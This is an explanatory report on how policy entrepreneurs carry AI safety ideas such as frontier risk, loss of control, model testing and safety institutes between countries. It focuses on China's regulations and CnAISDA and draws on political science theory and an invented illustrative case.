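# How policy entrepreneurs carry AI safety ideas between countries: China and comparable cases

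## What is a policy entrepreneur, and which AI safety ideas have crossed borders?

A policy entrepreneur is someone who invests time, reputation or money to get a policy idea adopted but cannot adopt it alone. In AI safety, some pick up an idea from another country, at a conference or in a foreign colleague's paper, and press their own government to act on it.

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* and credited the launch to years of groundwork by a small circle. They name Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese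 winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council. It is hard to establish whether such people cause a policy or are simply available when a government wants one. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades in other fields, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### The policy entrepreneur

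The American political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term "policy entrepreneur" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), though Mintrom (2019), in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, notes that others had used it earlier. Kingdon's entrepreneurs could be in or out of government, in elected or appointed posts, in interest groups or research organizations. They were all willing to invest their own time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return".

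Kingdon's term describes what someone does, whatever post they hold, and it overlaps with neighbouring roles. A lobbyist usually argues for a client, who may want the rules left as they are, while a policy entrepreneur has chosen the idea and wants something to change. The line is blurry because Kingdon also counted people in interest groups as policy entrepreneurs. Running an existing programme does not make an official a policy entrepreneur, but staking a career on a reform that no superior asked for does.

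Policy entrepreneurs are hardest to distinguish from advisers who only answer questions. The distinction matters most in China, where, as Singer and colleagues explain, academics often serve as the main conduits for policy ideas and advise senior leaders. A professor who explains foreign AI rules at a ministry's request is an adviser, while one who brings a proposal nobody requested, recruits allies for it and returns with it the following year is a policy entrepreneur. An outsider sees the same title and perhaps the same meeting in both cases, so useful evidence would show who raised the idea first and what the professor did after the first refusal.

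*A primer on policy entrepreneurs*, from the Australian policy site Power to Persuade, says that policy entrepreneurs promote approaches that are "new within specific contexts". A proposal that is routine in London may therefore count as an innovation in Beijing.

Two of Mintrom's observations apply to people who work across borders. First, credibility depends on the setting. It can come from expertise, a position in or near government, or a compelling life story. A reputation that impresses foreign scientists may therefore do little to persuade a ministry at home. Second, policy entrepreneurs don't work alone. In Minnesota, the campaign for school choice came from a close-knit team in which outsiders with grass-roots connections contributed ideas and experienced legislators contributed their knowledge of procedure. Mintrom would even call an organization a policy entrepreneur if it consistently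 trains and supports staff who promote new policies. All this makes it hard to assign credit. Case studies add to the difficulty because they often start from reforms that passed, which leaves out equally energetic people whose proposals failed.

### Transfer, diffusion and expert networks

Policy transfer is the use in one country of policies, institutions or ideas from another. The usual definition, from Dolowitz and Marsh's *Learning from abroad* (2000), also includes borrowing from the past. For example, the key elements of Britain's Child Support Agency, which collected maintenance payments from absent parents, came from the American enforcement system. Ministers announced the agency in 1990 and opened it in 1993. In *The British Child Support Agency* (2001), Dolowitz argued that the borrowing partly explains why the agency worked badly and why two successive governments spent considerable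 legislative time trying to fix it.

Stone (2001), in *Learning Lessons, Policy Transfer and the International Diffusion of Policy Ideas*, describes degrees of policy transfer, from copying, through blends of foreign and local practice, to mere inspiration. She also allows that officials may adopt the foreign vocabulary, a "shared discourse", without changing what they do. A Chinese document that contains a phrase familiar from British or American ones may therefore reflect shared vocabulary without any change in practice.

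Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy across many countries, whether or not any one person carried it. In *Transnational diffusion*, Gilardi (2012) treats as standard the definition that diffusion occurs when one government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". For example, Chile pioneered pension privatization in the 1980s, and other governments followed. Gilardi regards policy transfer and diffusion as essentially the same phenomenon. Research on the two differs mostly in method, with transfer researchers asking who borrowed what in a particular case and diffusion researchers looking for patterns across many cases.

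Similar policies can also arise without borrowing. Stone calls this an important counterfactual, because countries with comparable economies and politics may develop comparable policies independently. Gilardi recounts that in 1889 Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs across tribes because some of the tribes might have copied a common source. With AI, the risk is instead mistaking independent conclusions for borrowed ones. If experts in Beijing and London both fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, the Beijing experts may have learned the fear from London, or they may have looked at similar systems and reached the same conclusion.

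An epistemic community is a network of recognized experts who advise on policy and share values, a view of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. Haas (1992) gave the concept its standard form in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*. The experts' influence depends on uncertainty. Haas argues that when an issue is complex and technical, decision-makers turn to specialists, and the way the specialists present it can shape what decision-makers take their country's interests to be.

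His own earlier example was the Mediterranean Action Plan, a joint effort by coastal states to protect the sea from pollution. *Do regimes matter?* (Haas, 1989) describes how the plan empowered a group of experts, who then redirected their governments toward new objectives. Experts can thus gain influence from an international agreement as well as help to bring one about.

Most later research on such networks has looked at scientists. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, considers that focus too narrow. The Chinese case supports her, since it involves a career diplomat as well as a computer scientist.

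### The Bletchley summit

Many of the AI safety ideas that have since moved between governments were discussed at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

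The invitation to China was contentious. Six days before the opening, ministers said that China had accepted but that they would wait and see who came, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). The Chinese government took part, and the UK Government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI, and the companies Alibaba and Tencent.

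On the summit's first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories affirmed that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, including tools for safety testing. They accepted no enforceable obligation and noted twice that approaches could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government could agree about the risks and still choose its own policies.

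On the second day, a smaller group met. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed with ten AI companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. This was the main practical arrangement for measuring the danger that China had joined in describing, but the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists neither China nor any Chinese company among the participants. The governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which suggests why China was absent.

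The British and American AI safety institutes date from the same week. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised the British institute on 26 October (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), and his government launched it as the summit closed by making an existing taskforce permanent. The technology secretary told a parliamentary committee that its mission was to "minimise surprise" from AI advances (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the American institute in her speech to the summit on 1 November (Sandle and Holton, Reuters). It would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Its tasks included developing standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and giving researchers places to evaluate new risks (US Department of Commerce, *At the Direction of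 President Biden*, 2023).

### Six ideas

The ideas whose movement can be followed from country to country are these:

- Catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the models that qualified in November 2023 no longer do. The Bletchley signatories also included some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm; Singer and colleagues mention AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and help with developing dangerous pathogens. Many governments came to AI policy through other concerns, such as privacy, bias and harmful content.

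- Loss of control, or *shikong* in Chinese: a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. British officials described it in two strengths within two days. In the Bletchley Declaration, which China also had to accept, the phrase is "unintended issues of control". In their own press release, the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, they wrote of "humanity losing control of AI completely", and called it the most unlikely of the risks but an extreme one.

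- Testing for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators give a model tasks in, say, hacking or biology to learn how much it could help an attacker. The governments and companies in the second day's session wanted such tests both before and after a model's release.

- Risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or danger at which a developer or a government must act. "Red lines" are the strictest kind, marking what no system should be able or allowed to do. Some participants at Bletchley suggested that governments presume models dangerous until someone proves them safe, perhaps once the models reach a certain capability, so that each would have to pass through "gates" before deployment. The British chair recorded this as a proposal for future sessions, and nobody adopted it there.

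- Company safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out the risks it looks for and what it will do on finding them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published safety policies a few days before the summit, and participants pressed all frontier developers to publish and develop more.

- The AI safety institute: a government-backed body that studies, tests or helps set standards for the risks of advanced AI, whatever its official name. The name has proved changeable. By June 2025 the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

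These ideas differ in kind, and evidence that a country has taken up one doesn't show that it has taken up the others. Loss of control is a claim about what could happen, and a government can accept it by changing a sentence in a speech. An institute needs people, money and some access to AI models. Gilardi reports a related distinction by the political scientist Kurt Weyland between principles, which give policy-makers only a general direction, and models, which are worked-out designs. According to Weyland, governments tend to adopt models without major changes, while the same principle leads to quite varied results.

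Countries have adopted the AI safety institute more as a general principle than as a specific model, so the shared name is weak evidence that the institutes do the same work. The first institutes, in Britain and the United States, were new government bodies created to test AI systems. Singer and colleagues found that Canada, France and India instead assembled coalitions of existing institutions. Some institutes elsewhere concentrate on privacy or bias. CnAISDA is also a coalition. In mid-2025 it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of taking on testing at home, although several of its members ran their own evaluations.

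Kingdon's definition is too broad for identifying who carried these ideas between countries, since it would include a campaigner who paid attention only to their own country. In the rest of this report, "policy entrepreneur" means a person with both ties to their own government and international expertise, who works to get a foreign idea adopted at home.

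## How does a foreign idea become a domestic institution?

Political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists have each explained part of this process. An invented case helps show how the parts fit together. A computer science professor advises her country's consumer ministry, which certifies electrical goods before shops may sell them. At a conference abroad, she meets evaluators who test AI models before release for dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking. Nobody does this at home, and she decides that her country should start.

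### Bringing the idea home

The professor knows both the foreign evaluators and the officials at her ministry, two groups that have almost no contact with each other. Ronald Burt, an American sociologist, calls such a gap a structural hole and the person who spans it a broker. In *Structural Holes* (1992) and later work, he argued that people in the same group come to share information and opinions, so someone with contacts in two groups hears of options that neither group would have considered alone. The professor's position also gives her some power, because officials who have never met an evaluator depend on her account of how well the tests work.

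For *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), Burt asked managers at a large American electronics company how to improve its supply chain, and senior managers rated the answers. Managers whose contacts spanned separate groups were more likely to offer an idea, and their ideas received higher ratings. That fits the theory, though a company may also give its ablest people the widest contacts.

Some evidence on how ideas get adopted comes from campaigns for school choice in the United States, which sought to let families choose a school instead of being assigned one by address. In *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion*, Mintrom and Vergari (1998) found that policy entrepreneurs who were more involved in policy networks were significantly more likely to achieve their legislative goals.

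### Waiting for a policy window

Back home, the professor writes a proposal. Officials thank her and do nothing, which is the usual result according to Kingdon, whose 1984 book drew on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that run largely independently of each other:

- Problems. Officials live with many bad conditions and treat only some as problems to solve. A crisis, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme can move a condition into that group.
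- Policies. Specialists circulate proposals and revise them for years. The survivors tend to be workable, affordable and compatible with the specialists' values.
- Politics. This stream includes elections, changes of minister, the public mood and pressure from organized interests.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political interest coincide. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs use it to connect the three, often with a solution they prepared before the problem arose. In the invented country, the window opens two years after the conference. Criminals use a popular chatbot to defraud thousands of pensioners, and a new minister who campaigned on consumer protection wants to announce something within weeks. The professor has a draft ready. One of Kingdon's interviewees compared people like her to surfers, who must be ready to paddle when the big wave comes.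 She caused neither the frauds nor the minister's appointment, so an account that begins with her meeting the minister will overstate her influence.

Her proposal concerned weapons and hacking, but the minister's problem is fraud, so she also has to argue that one procedure would catch both. How people define a problem affects which solutions they will consider. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a text that warns of human extinction from AI, one that calls for faster development, and one that focuses on present harms such as surveillance. They argue that such narratives can limit which policies governments think viable. They use one text from each camp, which shows how the narratives differ better than it shows any effect on a government.

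Kingdon's politics stream needs some adapting outside the United States. In a one-party state, a leadership priority or a new five-year plan may open a policy window that an election would open elsewhere. Causes abroad matter too. *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Acharya's study of how Southeast Asian governments handled foreign ideas about security, lists four sources of demand for such ideas: a crisis, a political change at home, a shift in power among states, and the example of other countries. The first two fit Kingdon's framework, while the last two are international.

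### Tactics

In *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (2009), Michael Mintrom and Phillipa Norman identified four things that policy entrepreneurs do. The professor does all of them:

- Displaying social acuity, or reading people and situations well. She learns that the ministry's lawyers dread asking parliament for new powers, so she proposes to use the existing law on product certification.
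- Defining the problem. She stops talking about AI risk and describes the chatbot as an unsafe product that a company sold without a check.
- Building a team. She recruits the head of the certification office, who knows the procedure, and a bank's fraud investigator, who knows the victims.
- Leading by example. Her laboratory tests two local chatbots at its own expense, which gives officials a working test to look at.

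Mintrom later revised the list to treat social acuity as a personal attribute that people cannot readily acquire, and he added "scaling up" to the strategies. For the professor, scaling up would mean going from two chatbots to every model on the market. Mintrom also advises policy entrepreneurs to emphasize different points to different audiences while keeping the broader message consistent. This is harder when one audience is foreign and each can read what she tells the other.

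The list is more useful for describing what policy entrepreneurs do than for predicting whether they will succeed. People whose proposals fail also build teams and redefine problems, and whether a tactic looks shrewd or wasteful can depend on the outcome.

### Localization

The minister agrees that no company should release an untested chatbot. The certification office then decides what to test. It keeps the professor's timetable and her reporting forms, but it has no biologists, and it regards weapons as the defence ministry's business. Its evaluators will check whether a model writes scam messages, impersonates a bank or reveals personal data. The office moves the hacking tasks to a voluntary annex and drops the biology tasks.

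Acharya calls this localization, in which local actors actively construct foreign ideas, giving them "significant congruence with local beliefs and practices". Earlier scholars had mostly asked whether a foreign idea happened to match a country's existing norms, meaning its shared standards of proper behaviour. Acharya argues that local people create the match by grafting the idea onto something familiar, as the ministry did with product certification, and pruning what doesn't fit. The local practice may change as well. For example, an office that used to test kettles now employs people who question chatbots.

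In the typical course he describes, local actors at first resist the idea because they doubt its use or fear for their own institutions. Some then see an advantage in it and present it in terms their colleagues value. Grafting and pruning follow, producing new instruments in which local influence remains highly visible.

Several conditions favour localization, according to Acharya:

- Officials believe that the idea will add to the authority of their existing institutions without changing what those institutions fundamentally are. The certification office gains a new field of work.
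- Existing local norms are strong.
- Credible "insider proponents" support the idea, and their audience sees them as upholders of local values. Acharya warns that they must not look like "stooges" of outside forces.
- The local actors have a developed sense of being unique, and perhaps a habit of adapting what they borrow.
- The foreign idea leaves room for grafting, and people can prune it without losing its core.

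Strong local norms and a sense of uniqueness make a government more likely to change a foreign idea if it accepts one, but no more likely to accept it. Where people have already lost faith in a local practice, a foreign norm may replace it outright. In a comparison Acharya cites, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that the campaign against foot binding in China succeeded because national reformers already wanted to improve the position of women, while attempts to ban female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed because nationalists considered the practice integral to their culture.

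Acharya's main evidence comes from two proposals to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One was to create a security institution for the wider region, based on the idea of "common security" from Cold War Europe. ASEAN accepted it in modified form, began formal security dialogues among its members and took the central role in the new institution. The other proposal was to loosen ASEAN's rule against interference in members' internal affairs, and it produced only some weak policy instruments. Acharya attributes the difference to how far local actors could reshape each idea to fit existing norms and make those norms more attractive. Comparing a success with a failure in the same organization is good practice, but the explanation risks circularity, because a researcher who knows that a proposal failed can usually find some local norm that it conflicted with.

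People can also disagree about whether pruning has removed an idea's core. The core of the professor's proposal survived if it was that someone should test models before release, but not if it was that someone should look for catastrophic capabilities, because the ministry dropped that part and kept only the procedure. People disagree in a similar way about what happened to AI safety concepts in China.

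### Double loyalty

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied people in the professor's position in the field of human rights. In *Transnational Human Rights and Local Activism* (2006), she asks how human rights approaches to violence against women become meaningful in local settings. She gives much of the credit to intermediaries such as community leaders, activists and members of nongovernmental organizations. These "translators" understand both worlds, and they carry global ideas into local settings and local concerns into global ones.

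Their position gives them influence but also makes both sides suspicious of them. The professor's foreign colleagues complain that her country's tests ignore biology. At home, a rival asks in a newspaper whether she works for the foreign companies whose testing software the ministry will have to buy. She tells her colleagues that the voluntary annex is a first step, and the newspaper that the scheme is a natural extension of the country's own product law. She may sincerely believe both. A researcher who interviewed only the foreign colleagues, or read only the newspaper, would get a distorted idea of her aims.

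Merry distinguished replication, in which an imported programme keeps its foreign design with only superficial local changes, from hybridization, which merges foreign and local institutions. The ministry's scheme is a hybrid. She also saw a dilemma for translators, because an idea that resembles what people already believe is accepted more readily but brings less change. If the professor had insisted on the biology tests, the professor might have got nothing.

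### How policies spread without a carrier

Governments can also adopt similar policies without anyone like the professor. In *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish four ways one country's choices affect another's. They wanted to explain why so many countries privatized state companies, opened their financial markets and became democracies in the late twentieth century.

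| Mechanism | Why a government adopts the policy | Evidence that would support it | How model testing might spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger country or an international body changes the costs of refusing | The powerful party favoured the policy, and the governments most dependent on it adopted it | A large trading partner refuses to buy services that run on untested models |
| Competition | Rivals that adopt the policy win investment or customers | A government follows its closest economic competitors | A neighbour's "tested" label attracts foreign buyers |
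| Learning | Information from abroad changes officials' beliefs about what works | Measurable success abroad comes before adoption at home | Fraud falls in a country that tests its chatbots |
| Emulation | Officials copy what respected countries or experts treat as proper | Adoption follows prestige, with little connection to results | The ministry wants a testing office because modern governments have one |

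Coercion can be mild, as when a powerful country is so central to experts' discussions that everyone adopts its way of framing a subject. Governments may also welcome coercion. Simmons and colleagues cite James Vreeland's argument that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want an outsider to impose the conditions. A ministry might likewise blame foreign pressure for a rule it already wanted.

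Governments can draw the wrong lessons from other countries because officials cannot study every country's experience, so they look at conspicuous successes or at the countries they already talk to. Learning from results is even harder for catastrophic risks, because countries usually avoid disaster even without a policy. When a government adopts tests for such risks, officials have probably relied more on experts' arguments than on any record of success, which makes learning difficult to distinguish from emulation. Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007), in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, report that scholars who stress the social construction of policy trace its norms to expert communities and international organizations.

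These mechanisms can operate with or without a policy entrepreneur. The professor's ministry, for example, may have learned through her. The contrast still suggests where to look. If six neighbouring countries introduced model testing in the same year and only hers had such an adviser, a common cause is more likely. Simmons and colleagues also expect anyone who claims diffusion to show that domestic conditions alone cannot explain the timing.

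### Do policy entrepreneurs make a difference?

Most evidence about policy entrepreneurs comes from case studies. Mintrom's *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (1997) is a rare statistical test, covering school choice in the 48 contiguous US states from 1987 to 1992. Mintrom surveyed members of the education policy elite in every state by mail and used the replies to identify advocates who qualified as policy entrepreneurs. He found them in 26 states, leaving 22 for comparison.

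He then used event history analysis, a method for studying whether and when something happens. For each state and year, the model estimates a conditional probability:

P(the state acts in year *t*, given that it has not acted before *t*)

Mintrom studied whether legislatures in 48 states considered school choice over six years, and whether they approved it. After he controlled for rival explanations, the presence and actions of policy entrepreneurs significantly raised the probability of both. A state leaves the data for each outcome once that outcome occurs, so there are at most 288 observations for each.

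This is better evidence than a collection of success stories, because it includes states without a policy entrepreneur and states where nothing passed. Wikisum's *Mintrom*, a set of anonymous student notes, raises two serious objections. Policy entrepreneurs may emerge where a government already seems receptive, in which case receptiveness explains both their presence and the new law. Statistical controls help only as far as they capture that receptiveness. Survey respondents may also remember winners better than losers. If an advocate failed and respondents forgot the attempt, the survey would count that state as having had no policy entrepreneur, and the apparent effect of policy entrepreneurs would grow.

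The result is also hard to apply to AI policy. American states share a language, a federal constitution and a system of public legislative votes, and there are enough of them for statistical analysis, while a study of one ministry in one country has only a single case.

Many case studies start from reforms that passed, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a researcher studies ten countries that set up a testing office and finds an energetic adviser in every one. The advisers look indispensable, but the researcher cannot know whether they were without also studying countries that set up no office. If only one of ten such countries had an energetic adviser, the first impression was probably right, but if all ten had one, the advisers made no visible difference.

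Acharya sees a similar habit among scholars of international norms, who have often sought out cases of fundamental change and so avoided "the dog who didn't bark", meaning cases where no such change occurred. Kingdon judged policy entrepreneurs very or somewhat important in 15 of his 23 case studies and unimportant in only three. But insiders who are asked who was behind a reform will usually name someone. People who claim credit have reason to exaggerate their role, and advisers who failed rarely give interviews about it.

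### Four tests of individual influence

With only one case, researchers have to reconstruct what happened. Four tests help, and they apply equally to the Chinese experts and the invented professor.

One test is whether the person pressed for the idea before the government committed itself. The professor's memorandum predates the frauds by two years, so she wasn't merely endorsing a decision already made. Evidence that the ministry had started drafting before she wrote would seriously weaken her claim to have originated the scheme. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, since many people may have had the same idea at the time.

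Access means that the proposal reached the people who decided, by a route that someone can document. Minutes, a seat on the drafting committee or a minister's handwritten note on a memorandum would all count as evidence. But governments sometimes invite experts in because they have already made the decision and need respectable support, so it also matters what officials did differently after the meeting.

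An official text may have drawn on a person's draft if both contain wording found in few other places. The professor's draft gave companies 45 days to answer a failed test, a number she had chosen arbitrarily, and the ministry's rule has the same 45 days. That match is much stronger evidence than a shared phrase like "safe and trustworthy AI", which could have come from many other documents. Researchers need to check dates here too, because experts often repeat phrases that officials used first.

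The absence of foreign wording is weak evidence against foreign influence, because a skilful policy entrepreneur may localize an idea so thoroughly that no such wording remains. Acharya cites Geoffrey Wiseman's work on Soviet supporters of non-provocative defence, the idea of arranging armed forces so that they can repel an attack without threatening one. These supporters revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history, partly to avoid appearing to borrow from the West.

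One test of the professor's influence is to ask what would probably have happened without her. The other tests can show that she was in a position to influence the decision, and perhaps that her draft shaped the text, but not that the outcome depended on her. For that, a researcher needs comparisons with similar countries hit by the same kind of fraud, with other ministries that faced the same pressure without such an adviser, and with the options the minister had before her proposal arrived.

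Whether the government would have acted without the professor, when, and in what form are separate questions. After a scandal of that size, the minister would almost certainly have done something. The files show that officials had prepared a public warning and a system of fines, neither of which involved testing, and two neighbouring countries with similar frauds chose fines. The professor is therefore probably the reason the government chose pre-release tests instead of fines. She had much less influence over what the tests look for, and a model that could help make a biological weapon would still pass.

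## Who carries AI safety ideas into Chinese policy, and how do they reach decision-makers?

To influence AI policy in China, outside experts have often needed a problem that the Chinese Communist Party already worried about and a way to reach the officials writing a rule on it. They have seldom had to persuade Xi Jinping. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization in Washington, reached this conclusion by tracing the terms and clauses of finished regulations back to whoever first proposed them. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) gives mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company policy staff most of the credit for China's first two AI regulations. Neither regulation dealt with catastrophic risk, but both show how people outside the government got their concerns into binding rules.

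### The rules of 2021 to 2023

The first regulation, on recommendation algorithms, grew out of a dispute over a news app. Toutiao, from the company that later created TikTok, used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. Until then, the party had been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now an algorithm was making the choice. The party's main newspaper attacked Zhang's position within the month. In April 2018 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

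The CAC then had to learn how such systems worked. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The committee held workshops with academics and the large platforms and drafted technical requirements. The CAC did not publish its own draft regulation until August 2021, so outside specialists had more than two years to influence it. Sheehan is cautious about how much they did, and describes the committee mainly as a place where the CAC could study the technology and try out possible rules.

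In 2020 a magazine article caused a public outcry by describing how delivery companies' algorithms set routes and times that exploited riders and put them in danger. The article drew on work by Chinese sociologists. The final regulation, which four agencies signed in December 2021, requires companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The party wanted the regulation for other reasons, but without the sociologists it would probably have contained nothing about delivery riders.

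The regulation on synthetic media also began with a public controversy. In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the video went viral. Almost every early article about deepfakes in China's state media cited American research. The first, from August 2018, reported on a US military research agency's project to identify fake videos. So foreign ideas arrived through many journalists rather than through any one person.

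Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, promoted the milder term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and officials used it in the regulation's title. The term had entered Chinese discussion of AI only in 2020, and people outside China did not use it, so its appearance in the title is good evidence that Tencent influenced the wording.

Officials signed the deep synthesis regulation on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By April 2023 the CAC had drafted a third regulation, on generative AI. The draft required a chatbot's training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated it publicly, and in July the government issued a much less restrictive version. Their objections may have contributed to the change, but Singer and colleagues connect it to the leadership's wish to revive the economy after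 the COVID-19 lockdowns, a wish that would have favoured looser rules even without those objections.

Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes the whole process as a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- Real-world roots. A new product or a scandal creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit what officials can do about it.
- Xi Jinping and party ideology. These determine what counts as a problem and rule out some solutions.
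- The "world of ideas". Academics, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about what to do.
- The party and state bureaucracies. Ministries turn some of the proposals into regulations.

Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. The main difference from Kingdon's three streams is that proposals must pass an ideological filter. In 2018 Xi said that China must ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to others. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had directed the AI regulations himself, although nobody would have proposed anything that contradicted him.

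In the last layer, the CAC first brought its issues to the party's Central Committee. Once the committee approved a subject, the CAC wrote the draft, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries. It then added other agencies as co-signatories. An expert probably has the best chance of changing a rule while the CAC is still drafting it, before several agencies have agreed on the text.

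Sheehan started from rules that passed, a weakness his method shares with many studies of policy entrepreneurs. His method is also much better at detecting influence through published articles than through private memoranda.

### Why divided ministries leave room for outsiders

Chinese officials listen to outsiders partly because the officials disagree among themselves. In 1988 the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the model of "fragmented authoritarianism", in which ministries and regions adapt the centre's policies to suit their own goals and settle their differences by bargaining. In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, Mertha (2009) argued that others had since learned to influence policy through the same process. He identified three new types of policy entrepreneur: officials whose agencies oppose a policy, journalists and editors, and people in non-governmental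 organizations.

Mertha's main cases were disputes over dams. Supporters of one dam presented it as part of the campaign to develop western China. Opponents presented it as a threat to the country's cultural heritage, because the nearby irrigation works at Dujiangyan are more than 2,000 years old. This gave the Cultural Relics Bureau, and through it the Ministry of Culture, a legitimate reason to join the dispute. Mertha compared three hydropower projects and concluded that the outcomes differed because some policy entrepreneurs framed the issue more effectively than others.

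An official's job can also protect them from reprisal for raising concerns. Staff of a seismological bureau, for example, can safely point out the geological dangers of a dam. If they keep quiet, their bureau may look irrelevant the next time the government cuts posts.

How an expert describes a danger from AI probably affects which agency can act on it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles harmful content, while research ethics belongs more naturally to the science ministry. A scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai has argued for treating existential risk from AI as a national security issue, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI. If officials agreed, the security agencies would have a reason to get involved.

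Mertha's theory only partly fits the AI experts. The people he studied were mostly outsiders trying to stop something, while China's best-known AI safety advocates hold senior posts and want the state to do more. He also wrote before Xi took power. The Japan Forum on International Relations notes that scholars widely accepted the fragmented authoritarianism model at least for the years up to Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and asks whether it still holds. Xi has centralized power, and more subjects have become politically sensitive. Sheehan nevertheless found the debate on AI unusually open in 2023. The questions were technical and new, and ministries had not spent decades defending positions on them.

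Divisions between ministries can also block a proposal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026) argues that bureaucratic fragmentation could keep talks on AI safety from producing much practical cooperation, even if American and Chinese leaders endorse them.

### Routes to decision-makers

Company executives often dominate debates on AI policy in the United States, whereas in China academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*). This advantage for Chinese academics may be shrinking, because professors who want more attention to safety now compete for the leaders' time with people whose products have impressed those leaders. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the leadership invited AI pioneers to high-level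 party meetings (Carnegie Endowment 2025). DeepSeek's chief executive met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang.

Academics who sit on a ministry's expert committee can help write texts that the ministry then publishes. The science ministry's committee on AI governance issued eight principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. Such documents are soft law, so companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

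Ministry think tanks are more involved in the practical details of policy. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees and have them review AI projects in advance. A professor had first called for reviews years earlier. CAICT, one of the ministry think tanks, and a standards institute then announced planned standards to support the measures, on matters such as risk assessment and the skills reviewers need. People at CAICT can therefore influence what reviewers check.

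They can also decide that a foreign concern isn't urgent. *AI Safety in China* reported that CAICT has acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI that is as capable as humans across most tasks, but considers this unlikely in the near term and ranked it as a medium-to-low priority. An expert who disagrees has to persuade people at CAICT or find another way to reach decision-makers.

One alternative is TC260, a committee that writes national standards for cybersecurity and, increasingly, AI. In 2026 it published a report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are immediate, such as data leaks, but some of the suggested measures would limit an agent's autonomy or let people intervene. Standards can bring an idea like human control to engineers without a new law.

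*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, argues that many academic discussions have had limited influence on policy, while the CAC has stayed influential by working through TC260. If so, an expert in a TC260 working group may influence policy more than a famous one who writes articles.

The most prestigious route is a "collective study session", at which an expert lectures to the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, led the 2018 session on AI. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He and his co-authors warned that such AI might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and that without sufficient countermeasures the result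 would "inevitably be catastrophic". His lecture came three years before the paper, so the lecture is poor evidence that the Politburo heard the same warning. The Politburo did not hold another session devoted to AI until April 2025.

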